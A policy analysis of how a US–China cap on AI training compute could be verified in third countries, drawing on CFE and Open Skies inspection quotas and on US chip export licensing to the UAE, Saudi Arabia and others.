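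The argument depends heavily on that condition. Their own commentary notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons anyway. The council would also act by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block collective measures against a friendly state. Coercion on this scale would be hard to avoid with a limit of 10²⁴, because so many states could break it, whereas a limit of 10²⁷ would leave the two powers with perhaps a dozen host states to persuade.

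The draft handles Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, without requiring it to sign. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which might also suit a government willing to admit inspectors but not to join a treaty written by two larger powers.

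### How slow and visible relocation would be

Negotiators might accept some of these gaps, reasoning that relocation would be slow, easy to see, and exposed to pressure from both powers. That reasoning holds for new campuses. The Abu Dhabi project still had no operating capacity eighteen months after its announcement. Anyone who started building in response to a treaty would give the other side at least a year's warning.

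Renting gives much less warning, because a developer can begin a run within weeks of signing a lease if enough chips are free. In early November 2026, Chinese AI companies feared tighter American rules and tried to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the rules arrived, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)).

Satellite images are of limited help for a similar reason. Clymer's satellite classifier reliably found facilities as small as 10 MW, so a developer would have to split a 400 MW training run among about 40 sites to keep each one below that size. But the images do not identify a site's tenant, as the unknown owner of Nusajaya's chips shows.

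The most encouraging evidence concerns pressure, because the United States, acting without China, drew responses within about two weeks. Its November rule allows import restrictions or new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion (Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Singapore said almost at once that it was studying the details (Garekar (2026), *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). By 25 November, banks and funds had delayed or were re-examining four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres that serve Chinese companies, though no cancellations had been reported (Faisal (2026), *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relaying a Bloomberg report). A week later, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) carried a Reuters report, citing four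 people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese chips.

Before that, however, Washington left the gap open for about nineteen months between the H20 restrictions and the remote-access rule, long enough for five consecutive 100-day training runs. Washington could also withdraw the rule. Garcia Herrero expects its future to depend on trade talks before the current US–China truce ends on 10 January, and a measure that negotiators can trade for rare earths is weak support for a treaty. Pressure on some hosts may also send customers to others, as bank deposits have moved between tax havens. The rule's worldwide threshold should limit this, and Garcia Herrero mentions that the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland.

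The two powers would also have to want the same thing. Both would probably press Malaysia to stop a Chinese company from breaking the cap. But if an American company planned a run over the cap in Abu Dhabi and Washington chose to ignore it, Beijing would have to press the Emirates alone, and the Emirates get their chips from the United States.

A two-party limit could remove much of the risk by barring each country's companies from exceeding the cap anywhere and making them declare the computing power they own or rent abroad. China could then compare an American company's declaration with the host country's records, if the host agreed to share them. An Emirati or Indian company training for itself would still be outside the cap, though the two powers could withhold chips from it.

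## Inspection quotas in the CFE and Open Skies treaties

A cap that covered Emirati or Indian companies would need the UAE and India as parties, and each new party would want to know that the others were complying. European governments faced this problem with many more states at the end of the Cold War. On 19 November 1990 the 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Every signatory had the right to inspect, and the 22 states formed 231 pairs. The negotiators kept the number of visits manageable by fixing how many inspections each state had to accept, whoever carried them out.

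### The CFE quotas

Politicians and experts had also considered having the two alliances or a multilateral agency verify compliance, according to Koulik and Kokoski's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (1991), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In the end the states kept that responsibility. Each one ran its own inspections, judged its own findings, and decided whether to share them with its allies or raise a violation in the treaty's consultative group.

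The CFE treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* set each state's passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept, as a percentage of the "objects of verification" it declared. An object of verification was roughly a brigade, regiment or air wing with its equipment, or a separate storage site or airfield.

| Period | Inspections a state had to accept | Share that could be challenge inspections |
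|---|---|---|
| First 120 days, to check the declarations | 20% of its objects | 15% |
| Next three years, while states cut their forces | 10% a year | 15% |
| Next 120 days, to check what remained | 20% | 15% |
| Every year afterwards | 15% a year | 23% |

A challenge inspection was a search of an area of up to 65 square kilometres where the state had declared nothing. The state could refuse it. Each challenge inspection used up one ordinary inspection, so it did not increase the total.

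In February 1991 the NATO states declared 1,899 objects and the Warsaw Pact states 1,507. An annual quota of 15% comes to about 511 inspections for the whole continent. If every state had inspected every foreign object once a year, there would have been more than 70,000 inspections.

The treaty set minimum numbers of inspections and limited each inspecting state's share of a quota. Every state with objects had to accept at least one inspection of them a year, even Luxembourg, which had only two objects, 15% of which is less than one. Every state with territory in the treaty's area also had to accept at least one challenge inspection, including Iceland, which had no objects. No state had to accept more than half of its quota from the same inspecting state, so the Soviet Union could make at most 35 of the 70 or so yearly inspections in Germany's quota.

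Each alliance divided its active quota, the right to inspect others, among its members. A state could also inspect each of its allies up to five times a year. These visits counted against the ally's passive quota, so allies could use up inspections that the other side might have made. Koulik and Kokoski calculated that the six Warsaw Pact states could in principle inspect one another 150 times a year. The smaller members' quotas would have run out before that, but by the 1991 figures allied inspections could still have used up about half of the pact's passive quota of 226, leaving NATO almost none in Hungary, Poland, Romania or Bulgaria. Koulik and Kokoski thought that visits made only to use up a quota would go against the treaty, but the motive would have been hard to prove.

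The two alliances also disagreed about how to calculate the quota. NATO wanted to base it on a state's area and the amount of equipment there, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to base it on the number of units, storage sites and training camps. NATO officials objected that some states had many sites with small arsenals and others had a few sites with large ones. The final rule was closer to the Warsaw Pact's proposal.

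The choice of what to count would matter more for AI. If quotas depended on the number of data centres, a state with 20 sites of 1,000 chips each would accept three inspections a year, while a state with one campus of 500,000 chips would accept only the minimum. Counting chips seems the better rule because it would send inspectors to the places where a run above the cap is possible.

### Whose inspection it is

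Many of the objects in Germany belonged to other countries' armies. Normally the inspected state was the one whose territory the inspectors entered, but at a site that held only American equipment, the United States took that role while the inspectors were inside. It led the escorts and was fully responsible for any violation. Where American and German units shared a site, each government was responsible for its own equipment.

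An inspection of an American brigade in Germany counted against the American quota. Challenge inspections in Germany counted against the German quota, presumably because nobody could know beforehand whose equipment, if any, the inspectors would find. Another rule kept inspectors from concentrating on foreign forces. If American units made up a tenth of the objects on German soil, they could receive no more than a tenth of the inspections of declared objects there. The United States and Canada had no territory in the CFE treaty's area, so they accepted inspections only of their forces in Europe, about 25 a year for the Americans and two for the Canadians.

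CFE hosts were parties to the treaty, unlike the hosts in the INF Treaty, so they had already consented to inspections. They also had their own rights, including a place on the escort team.

For a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would be the host state and the United States would be the equivalent of a state with forces stationed abroad, provided that the parties could say whose data centre it was. Each tank in the CFE area belonged to one state's armed forces, but the chips in Abu Dhabi probably have an Emirati owner and an American user. If ten of the UAE's 20 sites in the eight-state example worked for American developers, counting sites by user would raise the American quota from 9 to 10 and lower the Emirati quota from 3 to 1 or 2. Counting them by owner would leave both quotas unchanged. The combined quota would be about the same under either rule, but the choice of rule would determine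 which government had to open the records.

### The 15% rule with eight states

Under the 15% rule, the eight states' 220 data centres would receive 33 inspections a year: 9 in the United States, 6 in China and 3 in each of the other six states. About nine of these could be challenge inspections, two in the United States and one in every other state, leaving 24 for declared sites.

This compares with 1,540 visits if every state visited every foreign site. Most of the reduction comes from visiting only a sample, which an inspectorate could also do. The quota's particular advantage is that the total doesn't depend on how many states have the right to inspect. A ninth state with 20 sites would add three inspections under the quota, compared with 380 if every state visited every foreign site.

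Quotas make verification much weaker. Koulik and Kokoski calculated the chance that random inspections would find a violation. If a fraction *p* of objects holds illegal equipment, the chance that *X* inspections find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*X*. With illegal equipment at 10% of objects, 20 inspections have an 88% chance of finding some, and 40 have a 99% chance. At 1% of objects, 100 inspections have a 63% chance and 300 have a 95% chance. NATO could make about 256 inspections of declared objects in the first 120 days, so it could expect to detect widespread violations.

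The eight states would have far fewer inspections. The table gives the chance that a year of random visits, all to declared sites, would include at least one illegal site.

| | One illegal site | 10% of sites illegal | 20% of sites illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (9 of 60 sites visited) | 15% | 64% | 89% |
| China (6 of 40) | 15% | 49% | 76% |
| Each other state (3 of 20) | 15% | 28% | 51% |

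Inspecting the same percentage of sites in every state would make cheating harder to detect in states with fewer sites, because detection depends mostly on the number of visits. If cheating took place at a tenth of each country's sites, the same percentage would give a 64% chance of finding it in the United States but only 28% in India. States with fewer sites would therefore need a higher percentage.

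A more serious problem is that a cap on AI training applies to each run, so a single large data centre can break it. Western experts in 1990 tended to think that a CFE violation would matter militarily only if it exceeded the limits by 20–30%, and a state could not hide that many tanks at a handful of bases. Koulik and Kokoski pointed out that if a state kept 10% more equipment than allowed and put the excess at only 1% of its objects, each of those would hold about ten times its permitted amount, which satellites or other means would surely notice.

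Inspectors would also have less time to find an illegal training run, which might last 100 days, than an illegal tank regiment, which would still be there next year. If visits were spread evenly over the year, the chance of one reaching the right site during the run would be about 4%. Splitting the run among four American sites would raise the chance of reaching at least one of them to about 16%, but inspectors there might see only a share of the work that looked innocent. Reliable records of past computing would bring the chance for a single-site run back to 15%, because inspectors could find the run after it had ended. A 15% sample would therefore be good at showing whether a state's declarations were broadly honest, but it could not be the main protection against a single illegal run.

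Koulik and Kokoski recommended mixing random visits with cued ones, which are chosen using intelligence. Under the half-quota rule, China could make only four of the nine inspections in the United States. If one of 60 sites were illegal, four random visits would have a 7% chance of including it. If satellite images and power records narrowed the search to ten sites that included the illegal one, the chance would be 40%. Random visits are still worth keeping because intelligence can be wrong, and most states have much less of it than the two largest powers.

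### Shared flights and shared pictures

The Treaty on Open Skies, which NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed in March 1992, used quotas for a different kind of inspection, in which members flew unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory. The treaty took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 parties. No part of a country was off limits, and the host could change a route only for reasons such as weather or safety (Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*).

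An annex to the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, obliged the United States to accept 42 flights a year, and Russia and Belarus to accept 42 between them. Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine had to accept 12 each, and the rest fewer, down to two for Portugal. Any two states could fly over each other the same number of times, and no state could make more flights in total than it had to accept. As in the CFE Treaty, no state could use more than about half of another's quota.

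Few pairs of states needed to use their rights. The annex listed 21 quota holders, which makes 420 possible one-way pairs, and the first distribution of flights used only 57. Eleven quota holders received flights over Russia and Belarus. Some flights were between former allies. Hungary could fly over Romania, and four of Ukraine's six flights were over Poland, Hungary, Romania and Czechoslovakia, with the other two over Turkey.

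States could also share a flight, which counted against the active quota of each state on board but only once against the host's passive quota (Arms Control Association, *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*). This suited states without aircraft of their own. *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef 2020) reports that European states and Canada made 57 flights aboard the American plane between 2002 and 2019. The United States made 89 shared flights on European planes over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

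Any party to the Open Skies Treaty could obtain copies of the pictures from any flight, including flights it had not joined. Portugal, for example, could study images of a Russian base that it had never asked to see. One flight could therefore inform 34 governments, making it more widely useful than a CFE inspection, whose findings each state could keep to itself. The parties made more than 1,500 flights, almost a third of them over Russia and Belarus. NATO members agreed not to fly over one another.

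The Open Skies parties divided up flights each year by consensus, which was a weak point. Russia had refused flights near its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognised as independent, and Georgia had responded by banning Russian flights. In October 2017 this dispute between two states prevented agreement on quotas, and no state made a regular quota flight in 2018. Under the treaty, a state's distribution from the previous year carries over if talks about it fail, but the quota flights stopped anyway.

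### How both treaties came apart

The CFE Treaty's two groups of states were out of date before the treaty took effect in November 1992, because the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved. According to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, the negotiators had expected the pact to end, so they wrote of two "groups of States Parties" and avoided the word alliances. But almost all of the basic rules, including the ceilings and the inspections, still depended on the two groups.

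The Soviet successor states divided the Soviet share fairly quickly, at Tashkent in 1992, with 6,400 tanks for Russia and 4,080 for Ukraine (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments*). States that changed sides were harder to handle. Poland joined NATO in 1999 but stayed in the treaty's eastern group. Under the text of the inspection rules, Poland and Russia were still partners who could inspect each other only five times a year, and Polish tanks counted towards the eastern ceiling. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the treaty on independence and later joined NATO without any treaty limits.

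In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that would have replaced the groups with a ceiling for each state and required a host's explicit consent to foreign forces. The NATO states refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reports that Russia stopped applying the old treaty in December 2007, including its provisions on inspections and detailed data, and that the NATO members stopped applying it to Russia in 2011 but continued applying it to the other parties.

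That arrangement lasted twelve years, until Belarus made it unworkable. CFE members had to send their military data to all the others, and NATO governments had long suspected Belarus of passing it to Moscow. In June 2022, after helping Russia invade Ukraine, Belarus said it was ready to resume inspections. NATO states could not easily refuse without breaking the treaty themselves. *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE* (Graef and co-authors, Just Security) argues that this problem, more than Russia's departure, pushed NATO towards suspending the treaty. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members announced their suspension the same day. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (Sullivan 2023) set 7 December as the date for the US suspension.

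Members of the CFE treaty destroyed, converted or moved more than 70,000 pieces of equipment by the higher estimates, and inspections continued among most of them for three decades, so it would be unfair to call the treaty a failure. Disputes over Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine would have strained any inspection system. The treaty's groups of states made things worse because they tied each state's rights to an alliance it might have left, and changing the groups required agreement from governments that were quarrelling over other issues.

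Open Skies had no fixed blocs, but its two largest members still left. The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing Russia's restrictions near Georgia and its 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The rule that gave every member access to the images then became a reason for Russia to leave too. Russia asked the remaining members for a legally binding promise not to pass images of its territory to Washington. Sixteen European states refused, and Russia left in December 2021 (Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*). American satellites could already take better pictures, so Graef thought Moscow cared more about its standing relative to the United States than about protecting secrets.

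BelTA's *MFA* (2025) quotes a Belarusian diplomat's estimate that the 32 remaining parties to Open Skies lost about 80% of the treaty's area. Belarus had shared Russia's planes and now has none. It asked Germany and Romania about leasing one, but they replied that such talks were impossible in the circumstances. Belarus is still a member but cannot fly, which shows how much a junior partner's rights can depend on its bloc.

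### Does AI have blocs?

The CFE method needs two groups whose members trust one another more than they trust the other side, and neither group can be too small. Among the eight states, the United States could plausibly form a group with the United Kingdom, France and Japan, but China would have no obvious partner.

Suppose the seven states other than China formed a single group. Their sites would be subject to 27 inspections a year. Under the half-quota cap, China could make four of the nine in the United States and one of the three in each of the other six states, ten in all. Only the seven could make the remaining 17, by inspecting one another. Meanwhile, they could make all six inspections in China. China would be very unlikely to accept this. Lifting the cap for China would solve that problem, but every foreign inspector in India could then be Chinese.

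India would fit awkwardly in either group. It belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS with China, and its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their shared border in 2020. India would probably want to inspect China more than anyone else. In an American-led group, it would have to ask the United States for the chance. The United States would presumably take three of the six inspections in China, the most the cap allows, leaving three for the other six members.

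The UAE has closer ties to both powers. It hosts American forces and needs American chips, but it joined BRICS in 2024 and trades heavily with China. Beijing might regard Emirati inspectors as American ones. Washington might fear that whatever they learned in an American data centre would reach Beijing, as NATO feared with Belarus. A single large chip deal could also move the UAE closer to either power. Poland's alignment looked much more settled until 1989, but within a decade it had left the Warsaw Pact and joined NATO.

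A third group of neutral states would be more realistic than forcing India and the UAE to choose a side. Under the half-quota cap, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could carry out the five inspections of the United States that China could not. This would make them very important to the treaty, but only if China believed their reports. Otherwise, the United States would in effect receive only four inspections a year.

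Open Skies seems a better starting point, because a state could hold a quota without joining any group. Members that formed a group could leave it with six months' notice. Sweden and Finland joined the treaty while outside NATO. Under its rules, India would have to accept three inspections a year and could carry out three. Without asking Washington, it could carry out two in China, if it allowed China two in return, and one in the UAE.

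The rule on shared pictures would need changing for AI. A photograph of an airfield reveals little that a satellite would miss, but an inspector's notes on an American data centre might help a competitor. The parties could circulate only the result of each inspection, such as the number of chips and whether it matched the declaration, and keep the rest between the inspecting state and the host. They should also avoid the consensus rule that stopped the 2018 flights. If the previous year's quota distribution continued automatically when the parties could not agree on a new one, a dispute between India and China could suspend their inspections of each other without stopping anyone else's.

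## American chip exports and the conditions attached to them

The United States can get access similar to an inspector's without a treaty, because American companies design the AI chips that most other countries want and Washington decides who may buy them. In return for chips, a buyer can agree to follow security rules, report how it uses the chips and let American officials visit. If it breaks these terms, it gets no more. Each buyer deals only with Washington, so Washington is the single hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In the eight-state example, this would need six links, one to each third state, while pairwise inspection among all eight states needs 28.

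### From application to loss of access

Suppose a company in Dubai wants to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia, or the firm that assembles the servers, must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an export licence. The application names the buyer, everyone who will use the chips, and the purpose. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review it, and BIS refuses the licence, grants it, or grants it with conditions. The conditions bind the exporter, who has to pass them on to the buyer. In the Gulf they have included security requirements, regular reports and limits on remote use by Chinese companies.

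When the chips leave, the exporter reports the shipment in a government database and must keep its records for five years. After delivery, BIS can send an officer to see whether the chips are where they should be, but this end-use check needs the host government's cooperation. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can add the buyer to a list of companies it cannot verify, which makes further purchases harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List, which usually ends those purchases.

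Washington can withhold future chip shipments much more easily than it can disable chips it has already delivered. If the planned gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi were complete and Washington then stopped all sales, the site would still have enough chips for nearly seven training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in the following 100 days. The threat of stopping sales is strongest while a buyer is still building data centers, as most of the Gulf is today. It would weaken once the data centers were full, and recover only as the chips aged and the owner wanted new ones.

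### From country tiers to country deals

Washington has changed its chip export terms repeatedly since 2023. Late that year the Biden administration extended its controls and effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, because it feared the chips would end up in China. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI thaw* reports that large projects in both countries stopped or ran late. Chinese companies then offered the Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

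The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced these case-by-case decisions with three tiers of countries. Eighteen close partners, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China and other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country, including India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, had an allowance of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, although companies that met security standards could apply for more.

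This rule would have supported a training cap more than anything that came after it. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 580 days on 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The rule also came closer to regulating training than any other American export policy has, by requiring licences to export the weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

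The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University describes the change as a gamble that competing directly with Chinese suppliers would bring in enough revenue and innovation to offset a higher risk of chips reaching America's adversaries. It thinks it is unclear which approach is better.

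The United States made deals with individual countries later that month, when President Trump visited the Gulf. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the UAE secured a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, G42's 100,000 chips a year would equal about 250,000 H100s, close to the 290,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

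Deliveries began on a smaller scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided that both met its security and reporting requirements. The National (2026) reported that in February 2026 G42 published a plan for an "enhanced assurance framework" to secure the chips' export, deployment and management. G42 was in effect proposing how to meet its supplier's concerns, which suggests that it wanted the chips very much.

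CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Emirati and Saudi partnerships could serve as prototypes for later American deals. It also warns that the partnerships could become American in name only without effective governance and continuing American leverage.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring chip licences for the UAE's largest buyers. The new terms, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, depend on who receives the chips.

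| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Military and other sensitive goods under the main licence exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Available |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Available |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Not available |
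| State-owned companies, government contractors and everyone else | Licence required | Not available |

A buyer in the last row can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, has 30 days to decide. A shipment does not need a licence only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list. BIS also says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund.

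The rule also moved the UAE into the group of countries with the best general terms. BIS still has to approve each recipient by name, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, despite press reports that everything from satellites to computing hardware was now licence-free. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, says the move does not by itself free any AI chips from licensing.

The list's most important feature for verification is that it names companies but no data centres. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42. The rule does not require either company to say where it will put the chips or what it will train on them. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, for goods of all kinds, which would mean fewer chances to set conditions. It estimates that the reduction in applications will save 25 hours of paperwork and $950.

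G42 and Core42 have 270 days from the rule's start to become US companies, or they must apply to keep their approval. The rule does not define when a company has become American. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42 (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*).

Under a two-party limit, this change could matter more than the rest of the rule. If G42 had an American headquarters, the United States would be its controlling state, so an American promise about American companies would cover it in Abu Dhabi. China could hold Washington responsible for what G42 trained there, though Chinese inspectors would still need the UAE's permission to enter. New shareholders might not change who controls G42. According to Lawfare, the UAE's national security adviser controls both G42 and the investment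 vehicle that took over the stakes in Chinese companies, such as ByteDance, that G42 gave up in 2024.

### What Washington gained

BIS justified the rule mainly by the military and commercial ties between the United States and the UAE. It cited their cooperation against Iran and its proxies, including during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. On diversion, it pointed to the UAE's export controls and to the BIS officer stationed there, who works with local authorities to stop smugglers.

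Leber and colleagues find it unclear what the United States got in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over its relations with China or Russia. State-backed companies can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that BIS had attached to earlier shipments. The limits on Chinese companies' remote access also ended, because they existed only in the licences. Leber and colleagues note that people close to Trump have benefited from Emirati connections, but acknowledge that the administration may simply regard the UAE as a top partner and want to keep it close.

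The criticism of the conditions is persuasive, because BIS gave up its power to write them and named no replacement. The criticism about remote access is somewhat weaker than it was, because the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies worldwide and should cover G42's sites. But that rule covers only Chinese customers, and doesn't limit the scale at which an Emirati or American developer can train in Abu Dhabi.

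The gain from bringing G42 under American jurisdiction has also been promised but not yet delivered. If the company becomes American by April, Washington will gain permanent legal authority over the UAE's main AI company, which is worth more than a set of licence conditions. If it does not, the administration will have to choose between cutting off a company it called trustworthy nine months earlier and extending the approval without getting anything in return.

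### Terms for Saudi Arabia, India and the United Kingdom

American regulations still require a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China and a few other places, wherever those companies are. The four third states therefore face quite different terms.

| State | Tier in January 2025 | Licence for advanced chips now | Where Washington can attach conditions |
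|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Middle, with an allowance | Required, except for listed recipients | Sales to unlisted buyers |
| Saudi Arabia | Middle, with an allowance | Required | Every sale |
| India | Middle, with an allowance | Generally not enforced | Sales to Chinese companies or sites that serve them |
| United Kingdom | Top, almost unrestricted | Generally not enforced | Sales to Chinese companies or sites that serve them |

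India has gained the most. Under the tiers it had the same allowance as the UAE, but an Indian company can now buy 100,000 chips with no conditions from Washington. Saudi Arabia has the strictest terms of the four, although it made its deal in the same week as the UAE. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to seek the Emirati terms.

A verification system with the chip supplier as its hub would therefore reach fewer states than it might seem. Of the thirteen third states in the middle estimate for 2030, only the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed licences for advanced chips until November 2026. The remote-access rule of that month added Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster, though it exempted buyers with American headquarters. Washington still has no regular means of imposing conditions on the remaining eight, which include India, Japan,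 France and the United Kingdom. A system that covered only five of the thirteen states would be weak.

BIS could extend its reach quickly, because the worldwide requirement is still in the regulations and only guidance keeps it from being applied. Companies and allied governments would resist. Microsoft, Nvidia and others lobbied against the earlier restrictions, saying they would hurt sales to allies and push those allies towards Chinese suppliers, according to The National. Allies might accept licences more readily if the conditions were uniform and the United States accepted the same ones at home.

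### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the supply chain for AI. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom; Saudi Arabia did not sign. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the text, which describes the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as "a shared endeavour".

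The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched less than a year earlier. It sets out a common way to identify what needs protection, from manufacturing know-how to ports and energy networks. It also calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), notes that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. Even so, some EU governments worried that its rules were too broad.

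In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports similar complaints about the wider group, which had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by the summer. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The security working group could still be useful, because its members could agree on one set of conditions for chip buyers, and Washington would not have to negotiate with each separately. Nobody has announced such a plan, and a group that includes many large buyers would probably weaken it.

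Pax Silica is also a poor basis for any arrangement that China would have to trust. According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), a draft American letter warned the 35 countries that had joined Pax Silica or a related statement on AI that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco signing by objecting to closed and exclusive circles, and Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of politicising the supply chain in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

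### What chip conditions do not reach

American export conditions are meant to keep chips and technology away from China, and critics who want tougher conditions mostly want more with the same aim. A proposal in Lawfare would have Washington ask the Gulf states to restrict their investments in Chinese AI companies, move government services off Chinese cloud providers, and invest as much in American data centres as American companies invest in theirs. None of these measures would limit the size of a training run, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi could keep every promise to Washington and still train a model at ten times a 10²⁷ cap.

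BIS could probably add the missing conditions without a treaty. It could require the operator to report any run above a threshold, keep records of what the chips did, and let inspectors test those records. Cloud companies would then have to ask their customers for information they do not now collect. But the United States has little reason to enforce a limit on its best customers as long as it has accepted none itself.

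No one inspects the hub either. American companies need no export licence at home, so supplier conditions can apply only to compute outside the United States and China, which Epoch AI estimates is less than a fifth of the world's total. In the eight-state example, they could cover 120 of the 220 data centres if BIS enforced its worldwide requirement. At present they would cover only the 40 in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, excluding those of the listed Emirati recipients.

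Smuggled chips escape export conditions entirely. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, says that smuggling networks are pervasive and that the United States has found them very hard to combat. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, enough for two simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each. If 5% of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year went missing, the loss would be about 62,000 H100-equivalents a year, a fifth of what one such run needs. Chips that report their own location would make these losses easier to notice.

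Smuggled chips would be a further problem under a two-party limit, because China would have to declare all its computing power, including chips that reached it illegally. A company that held such chips might prefer to hide them from its own government as well as from American inspectors. The two governments could solve this with an amnesty for chips declared in the first few months. Washington would dislike the amnesty, but it would include the chips in the count.

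The terms also shift with American politics. In August 2025 Trump loosened restrictions on some AI chip sales to China, on condition that the chipmakers gave the US government a share of the revenue. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), Gulf governments saw this as a sign that US policy was becoming more accommodating and transactional. In December the administration allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets this as a decision to protect America's lead at the frontier while expanding the market that funds it. Leber and colleagues think a change of leadership in Washington or shifting relationships in the Gulf could undo the UAE's upgrade.

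A government that expects the conditions on chip exports to change has less reason to build its policy around them. Countries that hosted American missiles in the 1980s had a promise that the inspection rules affecting them would not change without their agreement. Chip buyers have no such promise, and a treaty that relied on these conditions would have to provide one.

### The Chinese alternative

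American leverage depends on the lack of another good supplier. Lawfare says the United States is the only country that can provide high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit the quality and number of chips that Chinese firms can make. American Security Project replies in part that the controls also pushed Beijing to build its own industry and ceded influence over the Middle East's AI sector to China.

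Whether China could replace American chips withheld from another state depends on how high the compute cap is. A 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take roughly 640,000 to 1.2 million of the Huawei and Cambricon chips now on sale, which China could hardly spare for a customer abroad. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 6,400 to 12,000, which China could spare. An American threat to withhold chips would thus be fairly strong under a high cap but weak under a low one, which would also require monitoring many more states.

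A state can also resist American pressure by buying enough Chinese chips to keep its government services running and using the possibility of buying more as a bargaining point, even if those chips are not as good as American ones. The Gulf states have already done something like this. In Riyadh, Huawei's cloud division is helping the government build a data platform, and the UAE's main government services platform runs on Tencent's cloud.

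### Whether China could rely on American checks

If the United States and China agreed to a cap, the United States might offer its export checks as a way to police third states. China would have good reasons to refuse. American officers look for chips on their way to Chinese companies, and no Chinese official sees their findings. The United States would also often be checking American companies, which make up eight of the ten companies on the UAE list. If OpenAI trained above the cap in Abu Dhabi, China would learn of it only if the US government chose to report it.

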